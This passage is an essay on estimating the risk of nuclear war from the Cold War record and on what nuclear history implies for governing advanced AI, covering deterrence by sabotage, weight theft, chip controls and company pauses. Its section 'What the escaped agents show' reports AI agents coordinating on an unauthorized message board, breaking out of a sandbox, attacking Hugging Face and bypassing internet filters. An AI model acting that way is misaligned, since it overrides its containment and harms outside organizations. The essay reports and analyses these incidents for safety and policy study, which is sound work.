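| 10% | 1% |

Statisticians often reject a hypothesis if what happened would have had less than a 5 percent chance under it. The highest annual risk *p* that passes this test satisfies (1 − *p*)⁴² = 0.05, which makes *p* about 7 percent. Snow's forecast implied a risk of about 26 percent a year, so it fails easily. But a risk of 5 percent a year passes, although it would have meant an 88 percent chance of nuclear war by 1991. The test sets no lower limit above zero, because a risk of zero would have made 42 years without nuclear war certain.

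Bayes' rule shows how much survival should change someone's mind. The initial odds between two hypotheses are multiplied by the ratio of the chances they gave to what happened. An annual risk of 1 percent gives a 65.6 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe from 1949 to 1991, and an annual risk of 5 percent gives an 11.6 percent chance, so survival multiplies the odds in favour of the lower risk by about 5.7. Someone who thought the two risks equally likely in 1949 would be about 85 percent sure of the lower one by 1991. But someone who began 90 percent sure of the higher risk would still be about 61 percent sure of it.

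Survival is even less help in choosing between low risks. If annual risks of 1 percent and 0.1 percent start out equally likely, survival shifts the odds only to 41 to 59, in favor of the lower risk. Yet the difference matters greatly to people alive today. Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford, notes that at 1 percent a year, a child born now would have a less than even chance of living 85 years without a nuclear war. At 0.1 percent, the chance of a war in that time is about 8 percent.

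### Why the risk was not constant

The calculation assumes that 1962 was no more dangerous than 1972, which hardly anyone believes. If the risk was instead 30 percent in 1962 and 0.1 percent in each of the other 41 years, the chance of survival would be 67 percent, almost the same as with a steady annual risk of 1 percent. We therefore cannot tell from the absence of war whether the danger was moderate and prolonged or concentrated in one month. The right precautions depend on which it was, because avoiding crises would remove nearly all of a concentrated risk but perhaps little of a steady one.

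The years were not independent either. The Cuban crisis frightened both governments into setting up the hotline and signing a test ban, so a dangerous year may have made later years safer. Other dangers persisted, such as simulated missiles getting into the American warning system, which happened in 1962 and again in 1979. If the same hidden weakness was present throughout, 42 peaceful years count as fewer than 42 independent tests of the system's safety.

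The assumption of constant risk also affects forecasts. Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, argues that nuclear war is all but inevitable in the long run unless something major changes, because any steady risk adds up to near certainty. This is correct for a steady risk, but if the risk started at 1 percent a year and halved every decade, the chance of nuclear war ever happening would be only about 14 percent.

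### How long a peace must last to count as a change

Another approach is to compare the decades after 1945 with earlier history. In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), the computer scientist Clauset tested whether large wars had become rarer. He used a standard list of 95 wars between states that began between 1823 and 2003, and counted a war as large if it killed at least 26,625 people in battle, which put it in the deadliest quarter of the list. He explained the method again in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019).

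| Period | Large wars | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| 1914–1939 (part of the above) | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

The sizes of wars vary so much that the apparent sharp drop in large wars after 1940 could be due to chance. Clauset found that death tolls in wars with more than about 7,000 deaths followed a power law, in which extreme events are far more common than in a bell curve. By his figures, wars that kill at least a given number of people are only about 3.4 times as common as wars that kill at least ten times that number. A few enormous wars therefore account for most of the deaths, and long periods without one occur by chance.

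Clauset simulated many histories in which wars began on their actual dates but each war's size was drawn at random from the real list, so that the underlying danger never changed. About 62 percent of these histories contained a stretch of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars. The postwar period was therefore quite ordinary by this measure. University of Colorado Boulder's *Nothing unusual about 'the long peace' since WWII* (2018) quotes his conclusion that the pattern would have to last at least another 100 to 140 years to become statistically significant. Even with no large wars after 2003, the time needed would be only a few decades shorter.

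Clauset counted large wars anywhere in the world, including Korea and Vietnam, whereas Gaddis's "long peace" was a peace between great powers. A test limited to great-power wars would have even fewer wars to analyze. Rendall puts the average at about two great-power wars per century in the modern era. At that rate, the chance of no such war between 1945 and 1991 was about 40 percent, and it would fall below 5 percent only over a period of roughly 150 years.

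Other statisticians have found a change where Clauset did not. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, modelled battle deaths in wars of all sizes, not only the largest, and identified 1950 as the most likely date of a change for the better. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, also found a change around 1950, along with others in the 1830s, around 1910 and in 1994.

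These results conflict less than they seem to. Clauset concluded only that any change could not have been dramatic, and he admitted that he had few large wars to study. A method that also uses smaller wars has more data and might detect a change that his would miss.

But a date of around 1950 would not identify the cause, because it comes soon after both the first Soviet atomic test and the Second World War. It would fit deterrence as an explanation, but also Mueller's view that the memory of the war was enough to keep the peace.

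### The anthropic shadow

Some philosophers think the record is misleading in a more basic way, because nobody would be alive to study a history in which everyone had died. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued that people who estimate the risk of such catastrophes from past frequencies will systematically underestimate it. This bias is a selection effect, which arises because some outcomes would have left fewer observers or none.

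"Anthropic Shadow" gives the example of an eruption that has a 50 percent chance of happening in each period and leaves humanity a 10 percent chance of survival. Out of 200 such planets, 100 would have an eruption in one period, and people would survive on ten of those. People would also be alive on the 100 planets without an eruption. Only ten of the 110 inhabited planets, or one in eleven, would therefore have an eruption in their past. The true risk of one in two is 5.5 times what survivors would estimate from the histories of inhabited planets.

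The philosopher Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this arithmetic but not the conclusion. Survivors tend to find fewer eruptions than the true risk would suggest, but their survival is also evidence that the risk was low. Thomas shows that the two effects cancel.

Suppose people find two eruptions in 22 periods and want to know whether the risk of an eruption in each period is one in two or one in eleven. Among survivors, a history with two eruptions is about 15 times as likely if the risk is one in two. But surviving all 22 periods is nearly 80,000 times as likely if the risk is one in eleven. Combining these two ratios favours the lower risk by about 5,000 to 1. Someone who tossed a coin 22 times and got two heads would reach the same odds when comparing a one in two chance of heads with a one in eleven chance.

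The general reason is simple. If each eruption has a chance *q* of leaving survivors, the chance of a particular history with *k* survived eruptions in *n* periods is

*q*ᵏ × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The first factor, *q*ᵏ, is the same whatever *p* is, so it makes no difference when comparing one value of *p* with another.

Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies Earth's history and would still have existed if everyone on Earth had died. The Martian and a person on Earth know the same facts about the eruptions. The only difference is that the person on Earth could not have found evidence of an eruption that killed everyone there. Thomas argues that people should judge by the evidence they have, and that this difference is irrelevant.

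Thomas's argument rests on a disputed premise. In his example, the number of people who ever live depends on the eruptions, and some philosophers think a person should take that into account before trusting the ordinary odds. Thomas replies that nobody reasons this way about a coin toss that affects the future population. That seems right, because it would be strange if estimating a coin's bias required first settling how many people will ever exist.

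Even someone who rejects this reply has little reason to apply the anthropic shadow to the Cold War. In the original argument, when the annual risk of nuclear war is small, survivors should multiply their estimate of it by roughly 1/*q*, where *q* is the chance that such a war would leave anyone alive. A 50 percent chance of killing everyone would double the estimate, and a 10 percent chance would raise it by about a tenth.

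If we count people instead of whole histories, a war that killed half of humanity would leave half as many people to ask the question, so the correction is only a factor of two. It would be negligible for a war that killed a million people, the smallest catastrophe by the definition used here. Historians would have survived nearly every such war and would have known about it. We can therefore treat the absence of a limited nuclear war as ordinary evidence, although 42 years without one provide only a limited amount.

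### What close calls add

Airlines have become safer partly by studying near misses as well as crashes. Bennett suggests doing the same for nuclear weapons, though he says the known cases could at best give a lower bound on the danger.

Counting close calls is not enough to improve on the 7 percent ceiling. Bennett lists thirteen well-documented cases of possible accidental or unauthorized use. If all thirteen had occurred during the 42 years, they would have averaged about one every three years. Since none led to nuclear use, the same 5 percent test limits each one's chance of doing so to about 21 percent. Multiplying the frequency by this limit gives a ceiling of about 6 percent a year. If there were really 100 incidents, the limit for each would fall to 3 percent, but the frequency would rise nearly eightfold, and the ceiling would be about 7 percent again.

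Close calls are more informative when investigators can establish which safeguards failed in each. An analyst can then divide the path to war into steps and estimate the chance of each step separately. Hellman did this in a simple way, considering only crises over Cuba. *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009), a news article about his work, gives his inputs:

- an event that could start a crisis: 6 percent a year
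- such an event leading to a major crisis: 33 percent
- a major crisis leading to the use of a nuclear weapon: 10 to 50 percent

Multiplying these gives a 0.2 to 1 percent chance of nuclear use each year. Hellman estimated the chance of full-scale war at 0.02 to 0.5 percent a year, which corresponds to a 10 to 50 percent chance that the first use would grow into a full-scale war. He stressed that he had considered only one way for deterrence to fail, so the total risk should be higher.

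Some of these inputs come from very little data. Hellman considered three events that might have started a major crisis, beginning with the American missiles in Turkey. One of the three led to such a crisis, which corresponds to the 33 percent. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, one result in three is compatible with a true chance of anything from about 1 to 91 percent. The last two steps have never happened, so Hellman had to rely on judgement for them.

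*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) presents a more detailed model of a war caused by a false alarm. It uses a fault tree, a diagram that works back from the final disaster through the combinations of failures that could produce it. According to a summary published by IEET, the false alarm might begin with a research rocket that looks like a missile, a faulty computer chip or a wild animal. The country that detects it then decides in several stages whether the threat is real. The model uses different figures for calm periods and for crises, when officers may be more ready to believe an alarm.

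Barrett and colleagues' median estimate of the risk of an accidental war between the United States and Russia was about 0.9 percent a year, with a 90 percent range from 0.02 to 7 percent. Over 42 years, the lower figure would mean a chance of war below 1 percent, and the upper figure a chance of 95 percent. The range is so wide partly because public data are scarce. In their *Appendix and Supplement*, they give counts of the meetings American officers held from 1977 to 1983 to assess possible attacks, but say that little is public about other years or the Soviet equivalents.

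A later paper, *A model for the probability of nuclear war* (Baum, De Neufville and Barrett, 2018), covers many more ways a nuclear war could start but does not give a number for the total probability.

### The objection that the odds cannot be calculated

Some scholars think these models are mistaken in principle. In *The Missiles of 1962*, the political scientist Katzenstein (2025) distinguishes risk from uncertainty. Roulette involves risk because a player knows every possible outcome and its odds, whereas under uncertainty nobody has a complete list of outcomes, let alone their odds. Katzenstein argues that nuclear politics involves both, and that scholars have focused too much on risk.

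A fault tree can include only paths to war that someone has thought of, and experts can miss important ones. Katzenstein recounts that after the Cuban missile crisis, the film director Stanley Kubrick asked Schelling for a plausible way a nuclear war might start. Schelling had written carefully about accidental war, but he said he could not think of one. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb had also overlooked an important possibility, a reaction in the bomb itself.

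People also respond to danger in ways that change it. Katzenstein writes that Kennedy and Khrushchev came to see accidental war as a shared danger, which helped them settle the crisis. If leaders become more careful as the danger grows, the chance of war depends on how dangerous they think the crisis is, so an analyst cannot treat that chance as fixed.

These are good reasons to distrust precise figures. Katzenstein himself calls the writer Nate Silver's estimate of a 0.35 percent chance of large nuclear war each year "not unreasonable" in substance, and says it implies at least one such war in 200 years. Even if the estimate is right, it implies only about an even chance of one in that time.

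But the objection is weaker against rough estimates. Rendall agrees that past frequencies cannot settle the probability, but thinks history and theory put the annual risk closer to one in a hundred than one in a million. Hellman argues that even an estimate that may be off by a factor of ten or a hundred can guide policy. A risk of one in 100 million a year would be about the same as the risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity, and people could reasonably live with it. The records of October 1962 make a figure that low hard to defend for the Cold War, though they are much less help in choosing between annual risks of 0.1 and 1 percent.

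### What would narrow the range

Soviet data on false alarms would probably help most. If the archives showed that Soviet officers had received 100 serious warnings and dismissed every one at the first check, the chance of a warning getting past that check would very likely be below 3 percent, at least in calm periods. If several warnings had reached the General Staff before anyone noticed the mistake, the estimate would be higher. Records of warnings received during crises would be especially valuable.

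Governments could also study the risk more systematically. RAND found that the United States did not appear to have a consistent method for assessing the risk of accidental nuclear war. Clauset told Nautilus that a model of past wars that included who fought, where and why might shorten the 100 to 140 more years of peace needed to show that the decline in large wars since 1945 is not just chance.

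Even if better records let historians establish Hellman's first two inputs exactly, his estimate for nuclear use would still vary fivefold, because nobody knows how often a major crisis would end with a nuclear weapon being fired, and that has to be left to judgement. Adding the years since 1991, so that the count runs from 1949 to 2026, lowers the ceiling on the annual risk from about 7 percent to about 4 percent. The lower figure holds only if the risk stayed the same after the Soviet Union collapsed, several more countries built the bomb and the largest arsenals shrank.

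All this evidence comes from one sequence of leaders, accidents and decisions. A researcher who knew only whether each Cold War ended in nuclear war would need to observe about thirty of them to distinguish an annual risk of 1 percent from one of 2 percent with ordinary statistical confidence. To find out what kept the peace, the researcher would also need to observe some Cold Wars in which neither side had nuclear weapons.

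## What the record implies for restraint over advanced AI

Many people who build AI, and many who want to regulate it, compare it with nuclear weapons. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, recommends a history of the atomic bomb to his employees and has compared himself with Szilard, according to *The Trouble With the Nuclear-AI Analogy* (Foreign Affairs, September 2026, published in Russian translation by Minval). Leading AI researchers signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested a body like the commission that regulates American nuclear power stations.

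American officials have used the same history to argue for speed. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) quotes a commission that urged Congress in 2024 to fund "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race for advanced AI. It also reports that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

### What researchers borrow from nuclear history

Hatz reviewed 43 studies that use nuclear history to give advice about AI. Some deal with the uncertain early years of a dangerous technology, and others with international agencies, domestic safety rules or rivalry between states. The earlier studies mostly looked at the 1940s, when scientists foresaw a bomb that nobody had built. The later ones look more at inspectors and treaties. Hatz warns that AI may change faster than researchers can work out which period to compare it with.

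Few of these researchers want to copy a nuclear institution unchanged. Hatz found that they use the comparison in three ways that do not require AI and nuclear weapons to be very similar. First, they borrow concepts from it. Stafford and colleagues, for example, combined the theories of nuclear arms races and patent races, and found that spending on safety can increase the danger if it encourages a developer to release an immature system sooner. Second, they draw warnings from it, such as Boudreaux's conclusion from the Baruch Plan that rivals will reject any scheme that locks in one country's lead. Third, they use it to make radical ideas respectable. An international monopoly on computing power sounds less absurd because governments once seriously discussed handing the bomb to an international authority.

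Anyone who relies on deterrence, secrecy or control of materials to restrain AI is assuming that whatever made these methods work during the Cold War still applies, even if they have no theory of why the Cold War ended without catastrophe.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, adapts nuclear deterrence to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Under what it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, if one state tried to get superintelligence alone, its rivals would sabotage the project, first by covert interference and then, if necessary, by cyberattacks or bombs on its data centres. Expecting this, no state would try. The paper argues that the great powers are already more or less in this position, because large data centres are hard to protect.

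Nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to make a project fail, and the arithmetic is different. Let *G* be the value of success, *C* the cost of the project and *s* the chance that sabotage stops it. The project is not worth attempting when

(1 − *s*) × *G* < *C*

or *s* > 1 − *C*/*G*. If success is worth 50 times the cost, sabotage deters only if it works more than 98 percent of the time. High stakes made nuclear deterrence tolerant of error, because a small chance of an enormous loss was enough. They make sabotage a weaker deterrent, because even a small chance of winning is worth the money.

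A defender of MAIM could answer that rivals can sabotage a project repeatedly, and that the attacks might grow into a war, so a state considering such a project must also weigh the losses a war would bring. But then the threat is only as believable as a threat to fight a nuclear power over a data center. Schelling would reply that the threat need not be fully believable if the crisis could get out of hand. As before, the drawback is that this danger has to be real.

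The saboteurs also have to know when to act. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, 2025) argues that watching a rival's progress is harder than Hendrycks and his co-authors admit. A state could overlook the decisive project and fail to deter it, or mistake an ordinary project for the decisive one and start a conflict. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) points out that a country either has the bomb or does not, while the value of AI rises by degrees. Washington learned from the first Soviet test that the Soviet Union had the bomb, but a gradual improvement in AI may produce no such event.

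Researchers disagree about whether the computers should be vulnerable to attack. Hatz cites Baum and colleagues, who suggest that rival AI powers could coexist if each credibly threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. MAIM, however, requires such attacks to remain a serious possibility.

It is also uncertain whether a lead in AI would give a country any advantage that could justify a rival attacking it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) doubt the claim that powerful AI could give the United States a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to get its way indefinitely on everything, because the United States would first have to reduce the harm it expected from retaliation to a bearable level. In a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment examine how AI might reduce that harm, for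 instance by finding all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, disabling its command networks or improving missile defences. Partial success would not be enough, since even an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each of ten missile submarines would leave almost a 10 percent chance that at least one survived.

A rival might attack anyway if it believed the advantage was coming. Researchers disagree widely about how likely that is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at one extreme and Burdette and colleagues, who think preventive war is improbable, at the other. Private companies build American AI, but that may not reassure a rival. When a Google DeepMind program beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the victory as a sign of American state power.

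Patell and Guest therefore suggest that the United States promise not to use AI to threaten other countries' survival, and find ways to make the promise believable. A public promise works only if an aggressive government would lose more by breaking it than it could gain. That is difficult to ensure when the gain is lasting dominance, and a later government may not share the aims of the one that made the promise. Actions that made such aggression impossible would be more convincing, but many of them depend on technology that doesn't exist yet. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about realistic cases, in which rivals only suspect that the advantage is possible and need just some reassurance. They note that the United States at times designed its Cold War nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a war.

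Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, thinks even the usual image of two scorpions in a bottle is too optimistic, and prefers Schelling's game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and may both lose control. Chicken seems the better description for now, because nobody has identified a point at which neither side would gain much from a further lead in AI. The superpowers reached that point with nuclear weapons once both had missiles that could survive an attack. Boudreaux, whom Hatz summarizes, thinks the major powers are unlikely to agree until they share some idea of what a stable balance in AI would look like.

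### Secrets that fit on a disk

According to Hatz, the leaks that Toby Ord documented from the Manhattan Project led him to reject plans that postpone AI safety work until a developer is close to building a very powerful system. Such plans work only if the leading developer has time to spare, but even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, key ideas would leak and rivals would stay close behind.

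A leak could matter more for AI than it did for the bomb. A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a MIRI paper, puts the weights of the largest openly published models at about one terabyte. At a billion bits per second, copying that much data takes a little over two hours. Training such a model may require 10,000 to 100,000 specialized chips, but a few chips clustered together can run it.

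With Fuchs's description of the plutonium bomb, the Soviet Union still had to make the plutonium, but someone who steals an AI model's weights has most of the finished product. Tacit knowledge would help the thief improve the model or build its successor, but running the stolen model requires much less of it.

A government that deleted a dangerous model also could not prove to its rivals that no copies remained. After South Africa dismantled its bombs, inspectors could compare its remaining uranium with its production records. But Barnett explains that ordinary training leaves many copies of a model on many chips, and that the developer is best placed to hide one.

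Many companies publish their weights deliberately. The research group Epoch AI estimated that these open models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average (*Open-weight models lag state-of-the-art by around 3 months on average*, 2025). The gap can change with every release, and it partly measures how fast competitors learn for themselves, not how fast secrets leak. Still, it is close to the delay of at most two months that Szilard's friends gained in 1940 by withholding Turner's paper on plutonium. A delay of that length might help a company repair a flaw before others can exploit it, but it would do little for a government hoping to negotiate limits.

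### Chips and fissile material

Controls on fissile material did more than secrecy to slow the spread of the bomb, so people who want to control AI have looked for an equivalent. The usual candidate is the advanced computer chip. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, dominates production of the best chips and depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. The Foreign Affairs article describes a proposal by Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, to let only states with adequate domestic regulation have powerful chips. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", modelled on Eisenhower's offer of civilian nuclear technology, would also share the benefits of AI with countries that accepted the rules.

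In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker made an early case that outsiders could check compliance with such rules. As Hatz summarizes it, he argued that governments could make verification about as manageable as it is for nuclear weapons if they concentrated on hardware and developed the methods in advance. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker and colleagues described six layers of checks, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers, so that a cheater would have to defeat several at once. Much of this technology does not exist yet or has not been tested against a determined attacker.

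Barnett says a complete system might require governments to ban training runs above a certain amount of computing, move every large group of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track new chips from the factory. Inspectors from rival countries would check compliance. He cites the START treaties as evidence that hostile powers can accept intrusive inspections. This is encouraging, though the first of those treaties was signed in July 1991, when the Cold War was practically over.

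*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) opens with the talks of early 1963 on a complete ban on nuclear tests. The Americans wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. They never agreed on a number, so the treaty of that year covered only tests that each side could detect from outside. A limit on very large training runs follows similar reasoning, since a huge data centre is hard to hide from satellites and uses a great deal of electricity. Barnett expects developers to make progress below his threshold, as the nuclear powers did with underground tests, so he would also restrict research that makes training more efficient.

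Chips differ from plutonium most in how far efficiency gains can reduce the amount needed. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips today, 1,000 would be enough after a little over four years at the slower rate, or a little over one year at the faster rate. Bomb designers also learned to use less plutonium, but they could not cut the amount by a factor of 100.

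Horowitz and Kahn conclude that AI has no input that governments can withhold as they withhold plutonium. Reports of large-scale smuggling suggest that even strict export controls have not kept the best Nvidia chips out of China, and Chinese companies have a strong incentive to learn to make their own. Horowitz and Kahn argue that export controls give a country time before others catch up but do not stop the technology from spreading.

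Barnett accepts most of these facts. He lists smuggling, new chip factories and more efficient training among the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and he wants them to act before that happens. His disagreement with Horowitz and Kahn is therefore partly about how to use a temporary advantage. They would put the effort into standards for particular uses of AI, while he thinks gaining time is worthwhile because some models may be too dangerous to build at all.

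Inspectors would also face an accounting problem like the one they had with plutonium. If there were ten million advanced chips in the world and inspectors lost track of 1 percent, the missing 100,000 would be enough for one of Barnett's largest training runs. Chips are easier to count than plutonium dissolved in a processing plant, but they are not radioactive, so a hidden stock would be harder to detect.

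The similarity between hardware controls and controls on fissile material is closest before anyone trains the dangerous model. Each additional bomb requires more plutonium, but a trained model can be copied at almost no cost, and inspectors would then have to watch small groups of chips almost everywhere. That gives governments a reason to settle the rules early, although, as Barnett admits, nobody knows how to recognize when it would be too late.

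### Pauses, pledges and a new hotline

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their own work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in August in part of the training of its newest models, and a hold until 28 August on its largest planned training run of that kind. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted cybersecurity tests with outside partners and paused its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after another incident, OpenAI announced a broader pause (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). It also dropped an October release, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

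These pauses show that a company can interrupt profitable work without a law or a treaty. Like the biologists' pause of 1974, they were short and covered only certain activities. But an AI company, unlike a biologist, can benefit from breaking a pause without publishing anything. It can privately use a model to write its software or design the next model, and outsiders may never know. OpenAI and Anthropic also had good commercial reasons to stop, since their systems had just broken into other organizations' computers. A pause after an embarrassing accident is weak evidence that a company would stop if its systems were selling well and only its safety staff were worried.

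Amodei tried to address the problem of visibility in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026). He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, then coordinating the pace of progress within the industry, and later between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it (ANI news agency, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, 2026). If the evaluators can see everything and publish what they find, a company that cheats will have something to lose, as the biologists did. The later steps are harder. Kluth, who quotes President Trump's view that "Whoever wins AI wins," thinks it may be rational for each rival to keep racing, because each must assume that the other could cheat.

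On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. The Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, legally bound governments but gave nobody the job of checking that they complied. The accord's auditors could do that kind of checking if they have real access, but a company that dislikes their findings can leave.

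The United States and China also agreed that month to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The closest precedent is the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow, which required little of either side and gave them a way to explain an accident, but did not limit any weapons.

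The two countries had been more specific in November 2024, when President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI must never replace human judgement in launching nuclear weapons (Shanahan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). This was probably an easy promise, because few leaders want to give up that decision. But it addressed a real possibility, since the Soviet designers of Dead Hand had considered removing the human from the final step. Neither government can inspect the other's command system to check compliance.

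The agreement also sets a limit that everyone can recognize, as the ban on poison gas did. Most dangerous uses of AI have no such limit. The same model may help one person design a vaccine and another a pathogen, so people could hardly come to regard using it as wrong in itself. The nuclear taboo also drew on Hiroshima, which showed everyone what the weapon did. Several of the studies Hatz reviewed stress that no event has produced a similar consensus about AI. The Foreign Affairs article makes the same point and warns that waiting for such an event would be too dangerous.

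Nixon could give up germ weapons because he had nuclear ones. A company whose income depends on having the best model has no comparable substitute, so pauses of a few weeks are weak evidence that it would accept a pause lasting years.

### What the escaped agents show

The break-ins are the closest thing AI has to the close calls of the Cold War. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, inside a "sandbox" meant to cut them off from the internet. Gibbons describes in her War on the Rocks article how the agents set up an unauthorized message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, found a weakness that let them reach the internet, and attacked the company Hugging Face for information they needed for their task. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the research organization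 METR counted about 1,200 agents on the board, some 700 of which took part in the attack.

Anthropic also disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests since April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The Foreign Affairs article says Google and Meta also reported models getting out of test environments and onto the internet without permission.

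None of these incidents came close to killing a million people. To do that, the agents would have needed access to something far more dangerous than a technology company's computers, and the ability to do great harm with it before anyone could stop them. They were therefore further from catastrophe than B-59 was. The incidents are much better evidence that the barriers meant to contain AI agents are not yet reliable. OpenAI had every reason to close the gaps in its sandbox after the July attack, yet on 20 September another agent got past its internet filters and consulted an outside chatbot. Simulated missiles had similarly got back into the American warning system.

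The harmless endings should not be reassuring. If there have been six such incidents, all with the same chance of ending in catastrophe, we can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that this chance was below about 39 percent. That limit applies only to the models of 2026, because a more capable model that escaped in the same way could do more damage.

AI developers may also be able to learn from accidents faster than the nuclear powers did. Parker Jones's review of the Goldsboro accident stayed secret for more than forty years, but OpenAI and two outside groups published reports on the Hugging Face attack within about six weeks. Hatz mentions a proposal by Ortega that AI companies decide in advance which events they must report. Every list of nuclear close calls leaves out alarms that ended quietly, and the proposal would help AI companies avoid the same gap. If companies also reported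 the escapes that their safeguards caught at once, investigators could estimate how often those safeguards fail.

Whether anyone acts on these warnings depends on politics. The Foreign Affairs article argues that the incidents are unlikely to produce lasting pressure for oversight, because they are remote from most people's lives and have not yet caused large-scale harm. The history of nuclear testing partly supports this view. Even after Castle Bravo, a treaty against atmospheric tests took nine years.

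Gibbons concludes that "surety", the American military's word for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control, is much harder to achieve for AI. The military guards its nuclear weapons accordingly, whereas AI companies make money by distributing their models as widely and as quickly as possible. Unlike a bomb, an AI system can also look for ways around its safeguards, as the agents in July did when they worked together to get out of the sandbox.

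### Whether the comparison misleads

The Foreign Affairs article objects that people who want a nuclear-style regime for AI overestimate how well the nuclear regime worked. China and France joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992. Israel bombed nuclear facilities in Iraq and Syria, and Libya gave up its programme only under long American and British pressure. The absence of nuclear war is an equally doubtful success, because in October 1962 it depended on one or two decisions.

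The history in the earlier sections largely supports this. An AI inspectorate copied from the nuclear one would therefore probably fail without the pressure from powerful states that backed the original. Its job would also be harder, because private companies build most AI and governments struggle to keep up with them, whereas governments built the bomb and have kept it under close control.

Horowitz and Kahn reject the framework altogether. They argue that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a weapon, with uses in almost every industry. They would rather improve the bodies that already regulate medicines, aviation and telecommunications, and they think building a nuclear-style agency would take time away from that work. They do allow that superintelligence, if it is possible, might give its creator a lasting advantage. This is a large exception, because MAIM and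 Barnett's training limits both address roughly that case. People who think superintelligence is far off or impossible have good reason to prefer Horowitz and Kahn's approach, but those who expect it within a few years will find the approach poorly suited to the problem.

CISAC's *Today's AI Threat* warns that equating AI with a sudden nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. The phrase "Manhattan Project 2," for example, invites people to think that the first country to finish wins. The original Manhattan Project gave the United States a nuclear monopoly for four years, and four decades of danger followed.

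Gibbons, a more sympathetic critic, finds the comparison useful for showing how much power one person can have. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can release a model that might eventually help others harm millions. But voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an illegal order, while AI executives answer mainly to investors. She concludes that only regulation covering every company would be enough.

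Hatz replies to the critics that the differences often make the comparison valuable. By understanding why inspectors could track plutonium but cannot track software, governments can learn to look at chips instead. They can also learn what not to offer Beijing from the Baruch Plan, which looked to Moscow like a bid for permanent dominance. This is a good answer to anyone who calls the comparison useless, but a weaker one to the worry that politicians will misuse it, because they tend to borrow the famous names and leave out the qualifications. Hatz responds to that worry by arguing that scholars should keep correcting the comparison because policymakers already use it.

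*The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than reaching international agreements, and that the same was true of nuclear weapons. Nixon set a good precedent when he renounced germ weapons without waiting for a treaty. A government could require its own AI companies to report incidents, prove their models safe before release and admit inspectors, and it would benefit even if no other country did the same. But Nixon still had nuclear weapons to protect the United States, whereas a government that restrained its AI companies would have no equivalent protection if a rival's model escaped.
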